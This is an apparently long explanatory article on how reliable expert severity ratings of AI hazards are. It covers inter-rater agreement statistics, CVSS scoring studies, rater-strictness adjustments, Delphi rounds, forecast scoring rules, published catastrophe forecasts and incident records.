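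Suppose Ana rates three hazards 4, 5 and 6, and Ben rates them 6, 7 and 8. The hazards' averages are 5, 6 and 7, with a variance of 1. The raters' averages are 5 and 7, with a variance of 2. Ben's rating is always exactly 2 points higher than Ana's, so there is no leftover variance, and the ICC is 1 ÷ (1 + 2 + 0), or 0.33. Researchers who care only about the order of the hazards and the gaps between them use a *consistency* version, which leaves out the variance between raters and gives an ICC of 1 here.

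*Krippendorff's alpha* compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the ratings at random:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

One common version of alpha measures disagreement by the squared difference between two ratings. Ana and Ben are two points apart on every hazard, so their observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference between any two of their six ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0. The calculation ignores who gave which rating, so Ben's steady extra two points count the same as random error. Alpha is still useful for surveys like the Delphi study because it works even if each hazard has a different set of raters, and it has versions for ordinal scales.

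Ana and Ben therefore agree perfectly, a little or not at all, depending on the statistic. Ben's extra points do no harm if the scores are used only to rank hazards that both of them rated, but they matter a lot if a ministry acts on every hazard above 6 or if Ana and Ben rate different hazards.

Researchers can also calculate the ICC for the panel's average rather than for a single rater, which gives a much higher figure. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), the reviewers' ratings have an alpha of 0.443, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions. The same ratings have an average-based consistency ICC of 0.888, which is conventionally "excellent". Both figures are correct, because the average of enough raters is reliable even if individuals barely agree. If single experts have an ICC of only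 0.10, the average of 100 of them has an ICC of 0.92. A second panel of 100 similar experts would probably produce similar averages, but a reader who consulted only one expert would learn very little.

A low value can mean either that the raters disagree or that the things they rated are nearly alike. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people rated chatbots' daily responses to a user's worsening delusions. Alpha was negative for the four chatbots that stayed at the lowest level throughout, although the raters agreed most about these chatbots. An ICC calculated for only the Delphi study's five highest-scoring risks would also be close to zero, however carefully the experts had rated them, because those risks have almost identical means.

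### Analysts who disagree with themselves

The best direct evidence on how consistently people rate severity comes from computer security. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score common types of software flaw. The participants had used the system for 6.5 years on average. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups, each of which scored four flaws.

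The study concentrated on three of the multiple-choice questions from which CVSS computes its score:

| Question | Flaw | Share who chose the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| From how far away can someone attack? | Google Chrome | about 70% |
| | Adobe Acrobat | about 60% |
| Does a legitimate user have to do something? | Malicious code in a link | 76% |
| | Malicious code stored on a web page | 58% |
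| Does the damage spread beyond the flawed component? | Each of five flaws | about 60% |

The last two questions have only two possible answers, so random guessing would produce a split close to 50%. One participant said that if you ask ten people about the spread of damage, "you get 10 coin tosses". A single such answer can change the score considerably. Flaw A, which is invented, drops from a CVSS score of 8.6 to 7.6 if the analyst decides that a legitimate user has to act.

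Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them put at least one flaw in a different severity class, such as "high" instead of "medium". Depending on the flaw, 34% to 56% changed their answer. Across all 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down. This near-even split looks more like noise, since most of the changes would probably have gone in one direction if the analysts had learned something new about the flaws.

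These figures probably overstate how inconsistent CVSS scores usually are. Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users argue about. For the repeat survey, they picked two flaws that had divided people more than similar ones, plus two weaknesses that some participants didn't consider vulnerabilities. A small change in score can also change the class, since 6.9 is "medium" and 7.0 is "high". More than half of the participants said colleagues always or often review their scores, which should catch some errors before anyone acts on them.

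In the study, years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people chose the answers that the official guidance supports. People who consulted the guidance while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency has more to do with CVSS than with its users. The repeat survey gives this some support, because an analyst with a firm but mistaken reading of a question would make the same mistake twice, whereas an unclear question leaves people to decide again each time.

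A formula doesn't remove raters' habits in using numbers either. One participant thought a weakness deserved a low score and so chose "physical access" as the attack route to lower the total.

### Agreement on harm from AI

Ratings of AI hazards have had much less testing. In the AI Incident Tracker's pilot, agreement between two reviewers on the severity of harm that had already happened was only 0.31.

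The closest study of expert judgment is *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to people with mental health problems on eight factors of safety and quality. They shared a rubric and instructions, but their ICCs ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the often-used minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer could be fatal, and least about responses on ADHD. On one factor alpha was −0.203, which means they disagreed more than expected by chance.

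Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists and concluded that each was applying a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the patient engaged, and one emphasised the patient's culture. They argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that matches nobody's view, and that adding more raters won't help. This seems right if the philosophies caused the disagreement, but with three psychiatrists it's hard to separate a philosophy from the person who holds it. On some factors, one psychiatrist's ratings averaged as much as 1.69 points above another's on a five-point scale. A difference in strictness would also produce such a gap, and people who have to explain their ratings in an interview can usually find a principle behind them.

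Raters can agree well about AI when they can check the answer in a document. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how thoroughly published evaluations covered social impacts such as privacy, and pairs of them reached alphas of 0.75 and 0.83. An expert estimating harm in 2030 has nothing comparable to check, so even a perfectly worded scale will leave some disagreement.

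### Giving everyone the same cases

If raters use numbers differently, researchers can measure the difference and adjust for it. One method uses *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of cases that every rater scores along with the real ones. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed the method in 2004 to compare survey answers across countries. People in China had reported having more say in their government than people in Mexico did, but adjusting for how each group scored the vignettes reversed the order.

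For the pandemic that Ana rated 6 and Ben rated 8, the researchers could add two described outbreaks:

| Case | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Described outbreak that kills 100,000 people | 5 | 7 |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 6 | 8 |
| Described outbreak that kills 10 million people | 7 | 9 |

Both raters put the pandemic between the two outbreaks, so the researchers can convert their ratings to the same adjusted rating. Two vignettes give five possible positions: below both, level with the milder one, between them, level with the worse one, or above both.

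Anchors guide raters in using the scale, and raters' scores on vignettes show how they used it. The vignettes give the number of deaths, so Ana and Ben's different ratings must come from how they read or use the scale, not from disagreement about what would happen.

The method assumes that raters understand each vignette in the same way and that they use the scale for the vignettes as they do for the real hazards. The second assumption is doubtful for AI, because a vignette tells experts the outcome, while they have to guess the outcome of a real hazard. A cautious expert might give a described disaster a 9 but hesitate to go above 6 for anything uncertain. The adjusted rating is also coarse. "Between the two" covers everything from 100,000 to 10 million deaths, and narrowing the range takes more vignettes and more of the experts' time.

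### Adjusting for strict raters

The *many-facet Rasch model*, which the statistician John Michael Linacre introduced in the 1980s, estimates the hazards' severity, the raters' strictness and the boundaries between levels all at once. For any level of the scale above the lowest, it assumes:

ln(probability of this level ÷ probability of the level below) = severity of the hazard − strictness of the rater − threshold of the level

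A strict rater is reluctant to give high ratings. A high threshold means that raters in general are reluctant to move up to that level. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater chooses one level over the one below it. A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings.

To see how this changes a comparison, suppose the scale has only two levels, "severe" and "less than severe". Cybersecurity experts rate cyberattack, fraud experts rate fraud, and both groups also rate one shared case. For simplicity, everyone within a group is equally strict.

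| Case | Raters | Rated "severe" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared case | Cybersecurity experts | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Shared case | Fraud experts | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| Cyberattack | Cybersecurity experts | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| Fraud | Fraud experts | 65% | 1.86 to 1 |

The unadjusted ratings put cyberattack well ahead of fraud. But the cybersecurity experts' odds of calling the shared case severe were three times the fraud experts' odds, so the model estimates that the fraud experts are stricter by ln 3, or 1.10, on the log-odds scale. If the fraud experts had rated cyberattack, their odds of calling it severe would have been a third of the cybersecurity experts' 4 to 1, or 1.33 to 1, which is a probability of 57%. They gave fraud 65%, so the adjusted ratings put fraud ahead.

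The Delphi study also had a different group of experts for each risk. But each expert claimed more than eight fields on average, so most of the groups must share members. These shared members serve the same purpose as the shared case in the example. Someone could probably adapt the model to the experts' probabilities and check whether the ranking changes.

The first of the adjustment's two serious weaknesses is that it can't distinguish a rater who likes high numbers from one who believes AI is more dangerous than others do. Both give high ratings to everything, and the model treats both as lenient. This hardly matters for a ranking, since a general belief about AI affects all of a person's ratings, but it matters a great deal for a claim such as "a 21.5% chance of catastrophe", because the model would remove part of the belief that the survey was meant to collect. Vignettes with stated outcomes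 are better at separating how raters use the scale from what they believe about AI.

The second weakness is that the model assumes a rater is equally strict about every hazard. If biologists are alarmed about engineered pathogens but relaxed about everything else, the model attributes their alarm to the severity of the pathogens. Their alarm might be justified, since biologists know more about pathogens, or it might come from spending so much time thinking about them. Having outsiders rate pathogens too would show whether specialists are more alarmed than other people, but not which group is right.

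### Who chooses to answer

Adjusting for strictness cannot account for people who never took part, and a self-selected group can differ greatly from another group. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median probability of about 50% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%.

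The tenfold gap can't be attributed to self-selection alone. Kestin and Soares point out that they told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and ran their survey more than two years later, after a lot of progress in AI. The size of the gap also depends on which average is used, since the means were 50.5% and 16.2%, only about a threefold difference. But attendees who already knew the arguments well gave much the same estimates beforehand as those who didn't, so familiarity with the subject doesn't explain why the audience's estimates were so high. Self-selection very likely explains part of it, because attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title.

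The Delphi panel is much more expert than this audience, but its members also chose to take part. Comparing the ratings of experts the team invited with those of experts who found the sign-up form on their own would be a partial check. If the volunteers gave clearly higher ratings, readers would have reason to discount the average. Even if they didn't, the invited experts who declined could still differ from both groups.

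O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to treating researchers as forecasters. They argue that asking for a probability of extinction, as the 2023 survey did, reveals very little about the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked an open question about what one thing worried them most. No answer dominated. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%), and only 3% named existential risk.

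The 3% is compatible with the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was also subject to self-selection, since fewer than one in ten of the people they emailed completed it.

Their criticism is stronger against fixed lists of hazards. About 5% of their respondents worried most about hype, a concern with no obvious place among the Delphi study's 24 risks. Experts' agreement on the listed hazards is not evidence about hazards the list leaves out. Researchers could ask the open question first and use the answers to choose which hazards to have rated.

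### Whether more rounds help

Supporters of the Delphi method argue that repeated rounds improve experts' judgments. Saeri and colleagues give two reasons: anonymity reduces the pressure to conform or to defer to famous peers, and experts who misunderstood a definition can correct their answers after reading other people's reasoning.

Agreement can rise without anyone learning anything about the hazard. Suppose three experts rate a hazard 2, 5 and 8, see that the median is 5, and each move halfway towards it. Their new ratings are 3.5, 5 and 6.5. The spread and the width of an interval around the mean have both halved, but the mean is still 5. If the right answer is 8, the mean is as far off as before, and the expert who was right has moved to 6.5.

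Some researchers require raters to resolve their disagreements. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three annotators at a time independently rated how demanding test questions were for AI. They then discussed every question on which their ratings differed by two or more points until they reached a consensus. This is a sensible way to produce usable labels, and it probably catches careless mistakes. But only the ratings made before the discussion can show whether people using the scale reach the same answer independently.

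Discussion can also raise people's confidence. After the Harvard talk, the audience's median estimate rose from about 50% to 70%, and average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The audience had heard arguments and some objections from the moderator, but had not learned how AI would turn out. Delphi feedback is more balanced than a talk by one author, but it also consists of other people's opinions.

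The Delphi study's rounds don't seem to have cleared up the main misunderstandings. The published comments come from the second and third rounds, after the experts had seen one another's answers, and they include the ones in which experts turned the five-year financial threshold into an annual one. The expert who asked what to compare the harm with had already read similar doubts from two colleagues. The feedback had made the ambiguity obvious, but only the designers knew which comparison they wanted, so other participants couldn't resolve it.

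The evidence for Delphi's accuracy comes mostly from older experiments. The researchers Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them and found that Delphi groups were somewhat more accurate than the average of people who had never seen one another's answers. Many of those experiments used general-knowledge questions or short-term forecasts, on which some participants probably knew more than others and had good reason to keep their answers. It's much less clear who knows more about catastrophic harm from AI. To find out whether the rounds helped a particular panel, researchers would have to include some questions whose answers will soon be known, then check whether the experts' last answers were more accurate than their first.

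## Testing ratings against outcomes and forecasts

Suppose a panel gives AI-assisted cyberattack 8.6 out of 10, and by the end of 2030 such attacks have cost $3 billion and killed nobody. The panel could say that 8.6 described what might have happened, or that good defences prevented the worst. If the attacks had killed 50,000 people instead, they could say that 8.6 meant harm on that scale. Neither outcome can show that the score was wrong, because the score is consistent with both.

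### Turning a score into a claim

A testable claim names an outcome, a threshold, a date, a source of data and a rule for attributing harm to AI. For the hospital cyberattacks in the rewritten anchor, it might read:

> There is a 10% probability that a cyberattack on hospitals beginning between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031 will cause at least 100 additional deaths within a year. The death toll must come from a government inquiry or a peer-reviewed study published by the end of 2033, and the same source must conclude that the attack would have failed without an AI system. If no source meets these conditions, the event counts as not having happened.

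The last sentence guarantees an answer, but it also changes what forecasters are predicting. An attack that kills 200 people in a country that never investigates it counts as a no, so they have to consider the chance of an investigation as well as the chance of an attack.

Some public forecasting questions are explicitly settled by reports of harm, which are much easier to check than its causes. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosts the question *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* The question takes its definition of harm from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and resolves to yes if an official report or a major news organisation credibly blames AI for the deaths. Traders put the chance at 73%. A yes would establish only that a credible source blamed AI.

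Rules for attributing a disaster to AI vary a lot. Metaculus' question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks about events that cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post, explains that the AI system must behave unexpectedly, and that the question excludes disasters that humans ordered or caused through negligence, such as by failing to monitor the system. An attack by a terrorist who used a chatbot to develop a weapon therefore wouldn't count, although the Delphi study's experts would have counted it under weapons and cyberattacks. The negligence rule could exclude even more, since after almost any malfunction someone can argue that the operator should have been monitoring the system.

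Manifold's question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts incidents that would not have happened without the AI. It values each death at $10 million, so 100 deaths meet the same threshold as $1 billion in losses. In the Delphi rubric, the dollar value of a death varies.

The answer to a forecasting question can depend entirely on the rule for attributing harm to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses over five years would exceed $100 billion, the Delphi study's financial threshold for catastrophe. If most online criminals use AI by 2030, the losses from all crimes involving AI could meet that threshold even if total losses never grow, while the losses AI adds to those same crimes might be close to zero.

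### Scoring a forecast over ordered levels

The Delphi study's answers are close to testable forecasts, because each expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm. But the question published by MIT FutureTech is ambiguous. It asks how likely each level is "to occur" over five years, and minor and severe harm can both occur in that time. The answers can be scored only if they refer to the highest level reached.

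Weather forecasters have a suitable method for ordered categories, the *ranked probability score*. For five levels it is:

score = (P₂ − o₂)² + (P₃ − o₃)² + (P₄ − o₄)² + (P₅ − o₅)²

P₂ is the forecast probability that harm reaches level 2 or worse, P₃ the probability that it reaches level 3 or worse, and so on. Each o is 1 if the harm reached that level and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 4 for the worst possible one. Some versions divide the total by the number of terms.

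Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, forecast the same hazard. Ana gives the five levels 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and Ben gives them 10%, 35%, 45%, 10% and 0%. These are the distributions of hazards C and D from earlier, so both have a mean severity of 2.55. If the harm turns out to be severe, Ana's score is (0.80 − 1)² + (0.50 − 1)² + (0.20 − 1)² + (0.05 − 0)², or 0.93. The other outcomes give:

| Highest level reached | Ana's score | Ben's score |
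|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Minor | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Substantial | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Severe | 0.93 | 1.02 |
| Catastrophic | 1.83 | 2.02 |

Ben does better if the harm is minor or substantial, and Ana does better otherwise. Their mean severities could never have separated them.

Lower scores are better, and near misses are penalized less than distant ones. If the outcome is catastrophic, an expert who was certain of "severe" scores 1 and an expert who was certain of "negligible" scores 4. Experts can expect to score best by reporting what they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging.

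By default, every boundary between severity levels counts equally, which brings back the assumption of equal steps that made mean severity doubtful. Whoever runs the test can give the catastrophe boundary ten times the weight, and answering honestly will still be the best strategy.

A more serious problem is that the score penalizes forecasters only lightly for ruling out disasters. Ben gave catastrophe no chance, yet when one happens he scores only 0.19 worse than Ana. The *logarithmic score* is much harsher. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the level that occurred, which is 3.0 for Ana and infinite for Ben. That seems right for anyone mainly worried about disasters, but a single careless zero would ruin a forecaster's whole record.

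### How little five quiet years would show

Suppose a forecast gives each of 24 risks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and none does. Whether this counts against the forecast depends mostly on how the risks are related.

If the risks are independent, the chance that none of the 24 occurs is 0.88 to the 24th power, or about 5%, so five years without a catastrophe would be fairly strong evidence that 12% was too high. If the risks are perfectly correlated, either all of them occur or none does, and the chance of none is 88%. Five years without a catastrophe would then be the likely result even if 12% was correct.

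A comparison with a rival forecast makes the difference clearer. Suppose a sceptic gives each risk a 1% probability, and a reader initially thinks the panel and the sceptic are equally likely to be right.

| Relationship between the risks | Chance of no catastrophe if the panel is right | Chance if the sceptic is right | Reader's belief in the panel after five quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 79% | 6% |
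| Perfectly correlated | 88% | 99% | 47% |

If the risks were perfectly correlated, the reader would need 120 quiet years, or 24 five-year periods, to get as much evidence against the panel's figure as five quiet years would give if the risks were independent. A catastrophe would be far more informative, and in the perfectly correlated case it would raise the reader's belief in the panel from 50% to 92%.

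Saeri and colleagues say that catastrophic outcomes are "likely correlated", and there are good reasons to agree. A race between developers could worsen several risks at once, and some categories overlap. The true relationship probably lies between the two extremes, but nobody has estimated where. Saeri and colleagues don't claim that their figures, which summarise expert belief, would pass such a test.

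Another difficulty is that the headline probabilities are for a business-as-usual scenario. If governments or organisations add new measures against AI risks before September 2030, the experts can fairly say that the scenario they were asked about did not happen. The "pragmatic mitigations" forecasts might then apply, but someone would have to decide whether the new measures were the kind the experts had in mind.

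### What other forecasters expect

Outcomes will take years, so researchers often compare forecasts with each other. The best-known comparison for extreme risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent forecasting records, estimated threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 1% chance of human extinction. The experts' estimates were much higher. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few participants changed their minds.

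Saeri and colleagues quote tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030. Their own Delphi panel put the probability for dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, at least 60 times as high. But the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy. The two forecasts are compatible because they concern such different events.

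The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, asked about smaller events in a survey in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public said 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of such an event by 2031 of about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, although a product of two medians is only a rough guide to what any individual believes.

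The numbers make sense only next to their definitions:

| Forecast | What would have to happen | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or equivalent harm to society | September 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 75% (median) |
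| Metaculus, higher threshold | AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | End of 2031 | 25% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, harm event | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2031 | About 16% to 18% (calculated) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |
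| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | AI causes about 800 million deaths | 2030 | 0.01% to 0.35% |

Differences in definition explain much of the spread, but not all of it. Any event that meets the higher Metaculus threshold also meets the Forecasting Research Institute's, so meeting the Metaculus threshold can't be more probable. Yet Metaculus users gave it a 25% chance, while the Institute's experts and superforecasters gave the lower threshold less than 20%. Either at least one of these groups is wrong, or they understood AI's role in an event differently. Only 36 people had answered the Metaculus question by November 2025, so a few more forecasts could have moved its median a long way.

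The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is also higher than the Institute's figure for an event with a far lower death threshold. Part of the difference is probably due to the Delphi rubric including harms that build up gradually or have no price. The averaging method probably also contributes, since Saeri and colleagues report means, which a minority of very worried experts can pull up, while the Institute reports medians.

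Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is a weak test, since any estimate from 2.5% to 100% is within a factor of ten of 25%. Every risk in the Delphi study would pass it, including those the experts considered least dangerous.

They also warn that their participants, who are specialists in AI risk, may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters. Earlier research found that such specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. This is a reason to discount the catastrophe figures, but probably not everything the experts say. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about the Institute's smaller event.

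To judge forecasters before the outcomes were known, the tournament's organisers measured *intersubjective accuracy*, or how well participants predicted one another's answers. The participants who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This result is hard to interpret, because people who understand how others think may also understand the world better, or they may hold common opinions, which makes other people's answers easier to guess.

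The organisers also found that people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give them for biological and nuclear risks too. A general outlook on disaster may therefore influence a panel's answers on every hazard, so agreement between its averages for different risks is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Risk from AI or risk from everything

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the Delphi study on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the only comment, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they wouldn't change much, he suggested, AI may not have increased the risks at all, and may only be associated with them because people are building it into practically everything. The thread contains no reply from Slattery or his co-authors.

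This is a good objection, particularly for harms that are older than AI. Someone who expects election interference to do serious damage by 2030 will probably expect AI to be involved, and no survey question covered how much damage the same campaigns would do without it. The objection is much weaker for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because that risk doesn't exist without AI. If experts counted harm that would happen without AI, the ranking would favour older problems over risks that only AI can create.

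The Forecasting Research Institute's survey comes close to answering Grilo's question, because it covered catastrophes from AI and from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 10% chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and a 15% chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause. If progress is slow, the figure for AI is 2%, and the median expert attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. Dividing 2% by 30% gives a total of around 7%, about half the total in the rapid scenario. Dividing medians is crude, but the result suggests that the experts expect AI to add to existing dangers rather than just relabel them.

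The experts' explanations don't rule out Grilo's view. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. That could be true even if AI made no difference to whether the catastrophe happened. A survey could address this directly by asking the same experts to estimate each harm twice, once for the expected future and once for a world where AI stays as it was on a fixed date. The difference would be the amount of harm they think is due to AI.

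### Incident records as a test

Records of past harm seem like an obvious way to test severity ratings, but incident counts depend on more than how dangerous AI is. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that AI harm incidents have surged in recent years as organisations use AI more widely. Even if a panel had predicted this surge, that would not necessarily show that its ratings were right, because the count also rises when people use AI more, even if each use is no more dangerous, and when journalists become more interested in reporting its failures.

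Under-reporting probably affects some hazards more than others, which distorts comparisons between them. Suppose voice cloning leads to 10,000 frauds in a year and faulty medical software leads to 20 deaths. If news stories cover one fraud in a hundred and half of the deaths, the database will contain 100 frauds and 10 deaths. The ratio of frauds to deaths will appear to be 10 to 1 when it is really 500 to 1. A researcher who knew the reporting rates could correct for them, but they can't be calculated from a database of reported incidents alone.

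It's often unclear whether the harm in a recorded case would have happened without AI. When someone dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a news report can establish the death and the conversations, but usually not whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. Coders have to decide anyway, so a strict coder and a lenient one will count different numbers of deaths from the same reports.

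The record is least useful for the disasters that account for most of the expected harm. It contains no AI-caused event with a million deaths, but a short record without such an event rules out only very high annual risks. If AI had a 53% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be a 5% chance of four years without one. The systems also change so quickly that four safe years with the old ones are weak evidence about the next four.

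Incident records expose forecasts that were too low much more easily than forecasts that were too high. If an expert gives a hazard a 2% chance of killing anyone by 2030 and a coroner attributes a death to it in 2027, the forecast looks too low, however many other deaths went unrecorded. If an expert gives a high chance and no death is recorded, the expert can still argue that deaths went unreported.

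One solution is to forecast reported losses. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what cybercrime losses the FBI will report, so their answers can be scored despite under-reporting. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects $25 billion for 2026, $35 billion for 2028 and $46 billion for 2031. If it is rapid, the figures are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion. The first forecasts can be checked within about a year. But the forecasts depend on the pace of AI progress by 2030, so if the FBI reports $28 billion for 2026, it would be unclear which set to score.

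Researchers could add several forecasting questions to a severity survey, such as questions about fraud losses. Poor forecasts of fraud losses would be a reason for caution about the same experts' ratings of engineered pathogens, though good forecasts wouldn't prove those ratings right. Organisations can also use the results to decide how much weight to give each expert's judgment.

### Software flaws, where outcomes exist

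Unlike AI hazard research, computer security has many rated software flaws and records of which ones attackers later exploited. Researchers have used these records to test CVSS, the formula that scores the flaws from 0 to 10, against real attacks.

An early test, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), treated the score like a medical test, with a medium or high score as a positive result. The *sensitivity*, or share of exploited flaws that scored medium or high, was 79% overall and 97% for flaws in exploit kits, the ready-made attack tools that criminals buy and sell. But the *specificity*, or share of unexploited flaws that scored low, was poor enough that the paper compares the result to causing a medical panic among healthy people.

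A hypothetical example shows how poor specificity wastes work. Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws. Of these 50, 40 are scored medium or high, but so are 700 of the other 950. A team that fixes everything scored medium or high will repair 740 flaws, about 95% of which nobody would have attacked.

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) argues that CVSS covers severity but gives defenders no measure of threat. The paper uses data on past flaws to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 12 months of its disclosure, with a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet. Later versions cover the next 30 days, with new probabilities published daily. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), by EPSS's developers, reports that CVSS does not adequately capture what drives exploitation, based on earlier studies and its own evidence.

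EPSS gives a probability, a date and an outcome, so other people can check it for errors. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) reports that a 2021 version had an AUC of 0.838. This means the model gives a randomly chosen exploited flaw a higher probability than a randomly chosen unexploited one about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) found that fewer than 20% of the flaws it checked in the US government's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities had received an EPSS probability above 50% before they entered the catalogue. This doesn't show that EPSS is poorly calibrated, because a test of calibration must also count the flaws that nobody exploited. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 flaws a 60% chance of being exploited and 15,000 flaws a 2% chance. Attackers will exploit about 60 flaws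 from the first group and 300 from the second, so only about 17% of the exploited flaws will have had a probability above 50%.

The same study found that 12 of 13 exploited flaws had a CVSS score above 7, and it argues that all 13 should have scored above 9 because attackers were using them. This seems to confuse how severe a flaw is with whether attackers use it, since a minor flaw doesn't do more damage per attack when it is popular with attackers. The 13 flaws also don't show that CVSS predicts attacks, because many unexploited flaws may have scored just as high.

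CVSS and EPSS measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* reports that a comparison of four scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws found only five in every system's top 100. Companies that followed different lists would have fixed mostly different flaws.

Even these outcomes are imperfect. *Ties at the Top* (2026), a later comparison of CVSS and EPSS, uses entry into the government's catalogue as its outcome and points out that the date of entry isn't the date attacks began. A flaw may never enter the catalogue if nobody notices the attacks that use it. All these tests check only whether attackers used a flaw, so they don't show whether flaws with higher impact ratings did more damage once used. Testing the impact rating, the part of CVSS closest to severity, would require comparing it with that damage.

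Security researchers needed thousands of flaws, a shared catalogue and frequent updates to learn this much, while the Delphi study has only 24 hazards and one five-year period. Its designers can still copy the security researchers' most useful decision, which was to forecast likelihood separately instead of expecting a severity score to predict it.

### Scores for laboratory protocols

Researchers can also test a score by experiment when they can try out what it rates. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rates the feasibility of laboratory protocols written by AI models on a ten-point scale. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at generating protocols and solving laboratory problems. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AISI tested one such capability in a real laboratory, and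 that its internal studies found that novices can succeed at difficult tasks with a language model's help.

These experiments are much better evidence of what AI can do than a rating alone, but they don't by themselves validate the ten-point score. To validate it, AISI would have to try protocols from across the scale and check whether those with high scores work more often than those with low ones. AISI doesn't appear to have published such a comparison. If a laboratory tries only the protocols that reviewers rated highly, successes show that some of those protocols work, but not whether the ones reviewers rejected would have worked too.

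Cost is one likely reason. AISI describes experiments with people as easy to interpret but slow, expensive and hard to scale, while automated question sets are cheap but harder to interpret. AISI could limit the expense by testing a small sample of harmless protocols, perhaps ten with high scores and ten with low ones. Twenty results would give only a rough estimate of how well the score predicts success, but they would be enough to show if the two were almost unrelated.

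## Pooling expert judgments

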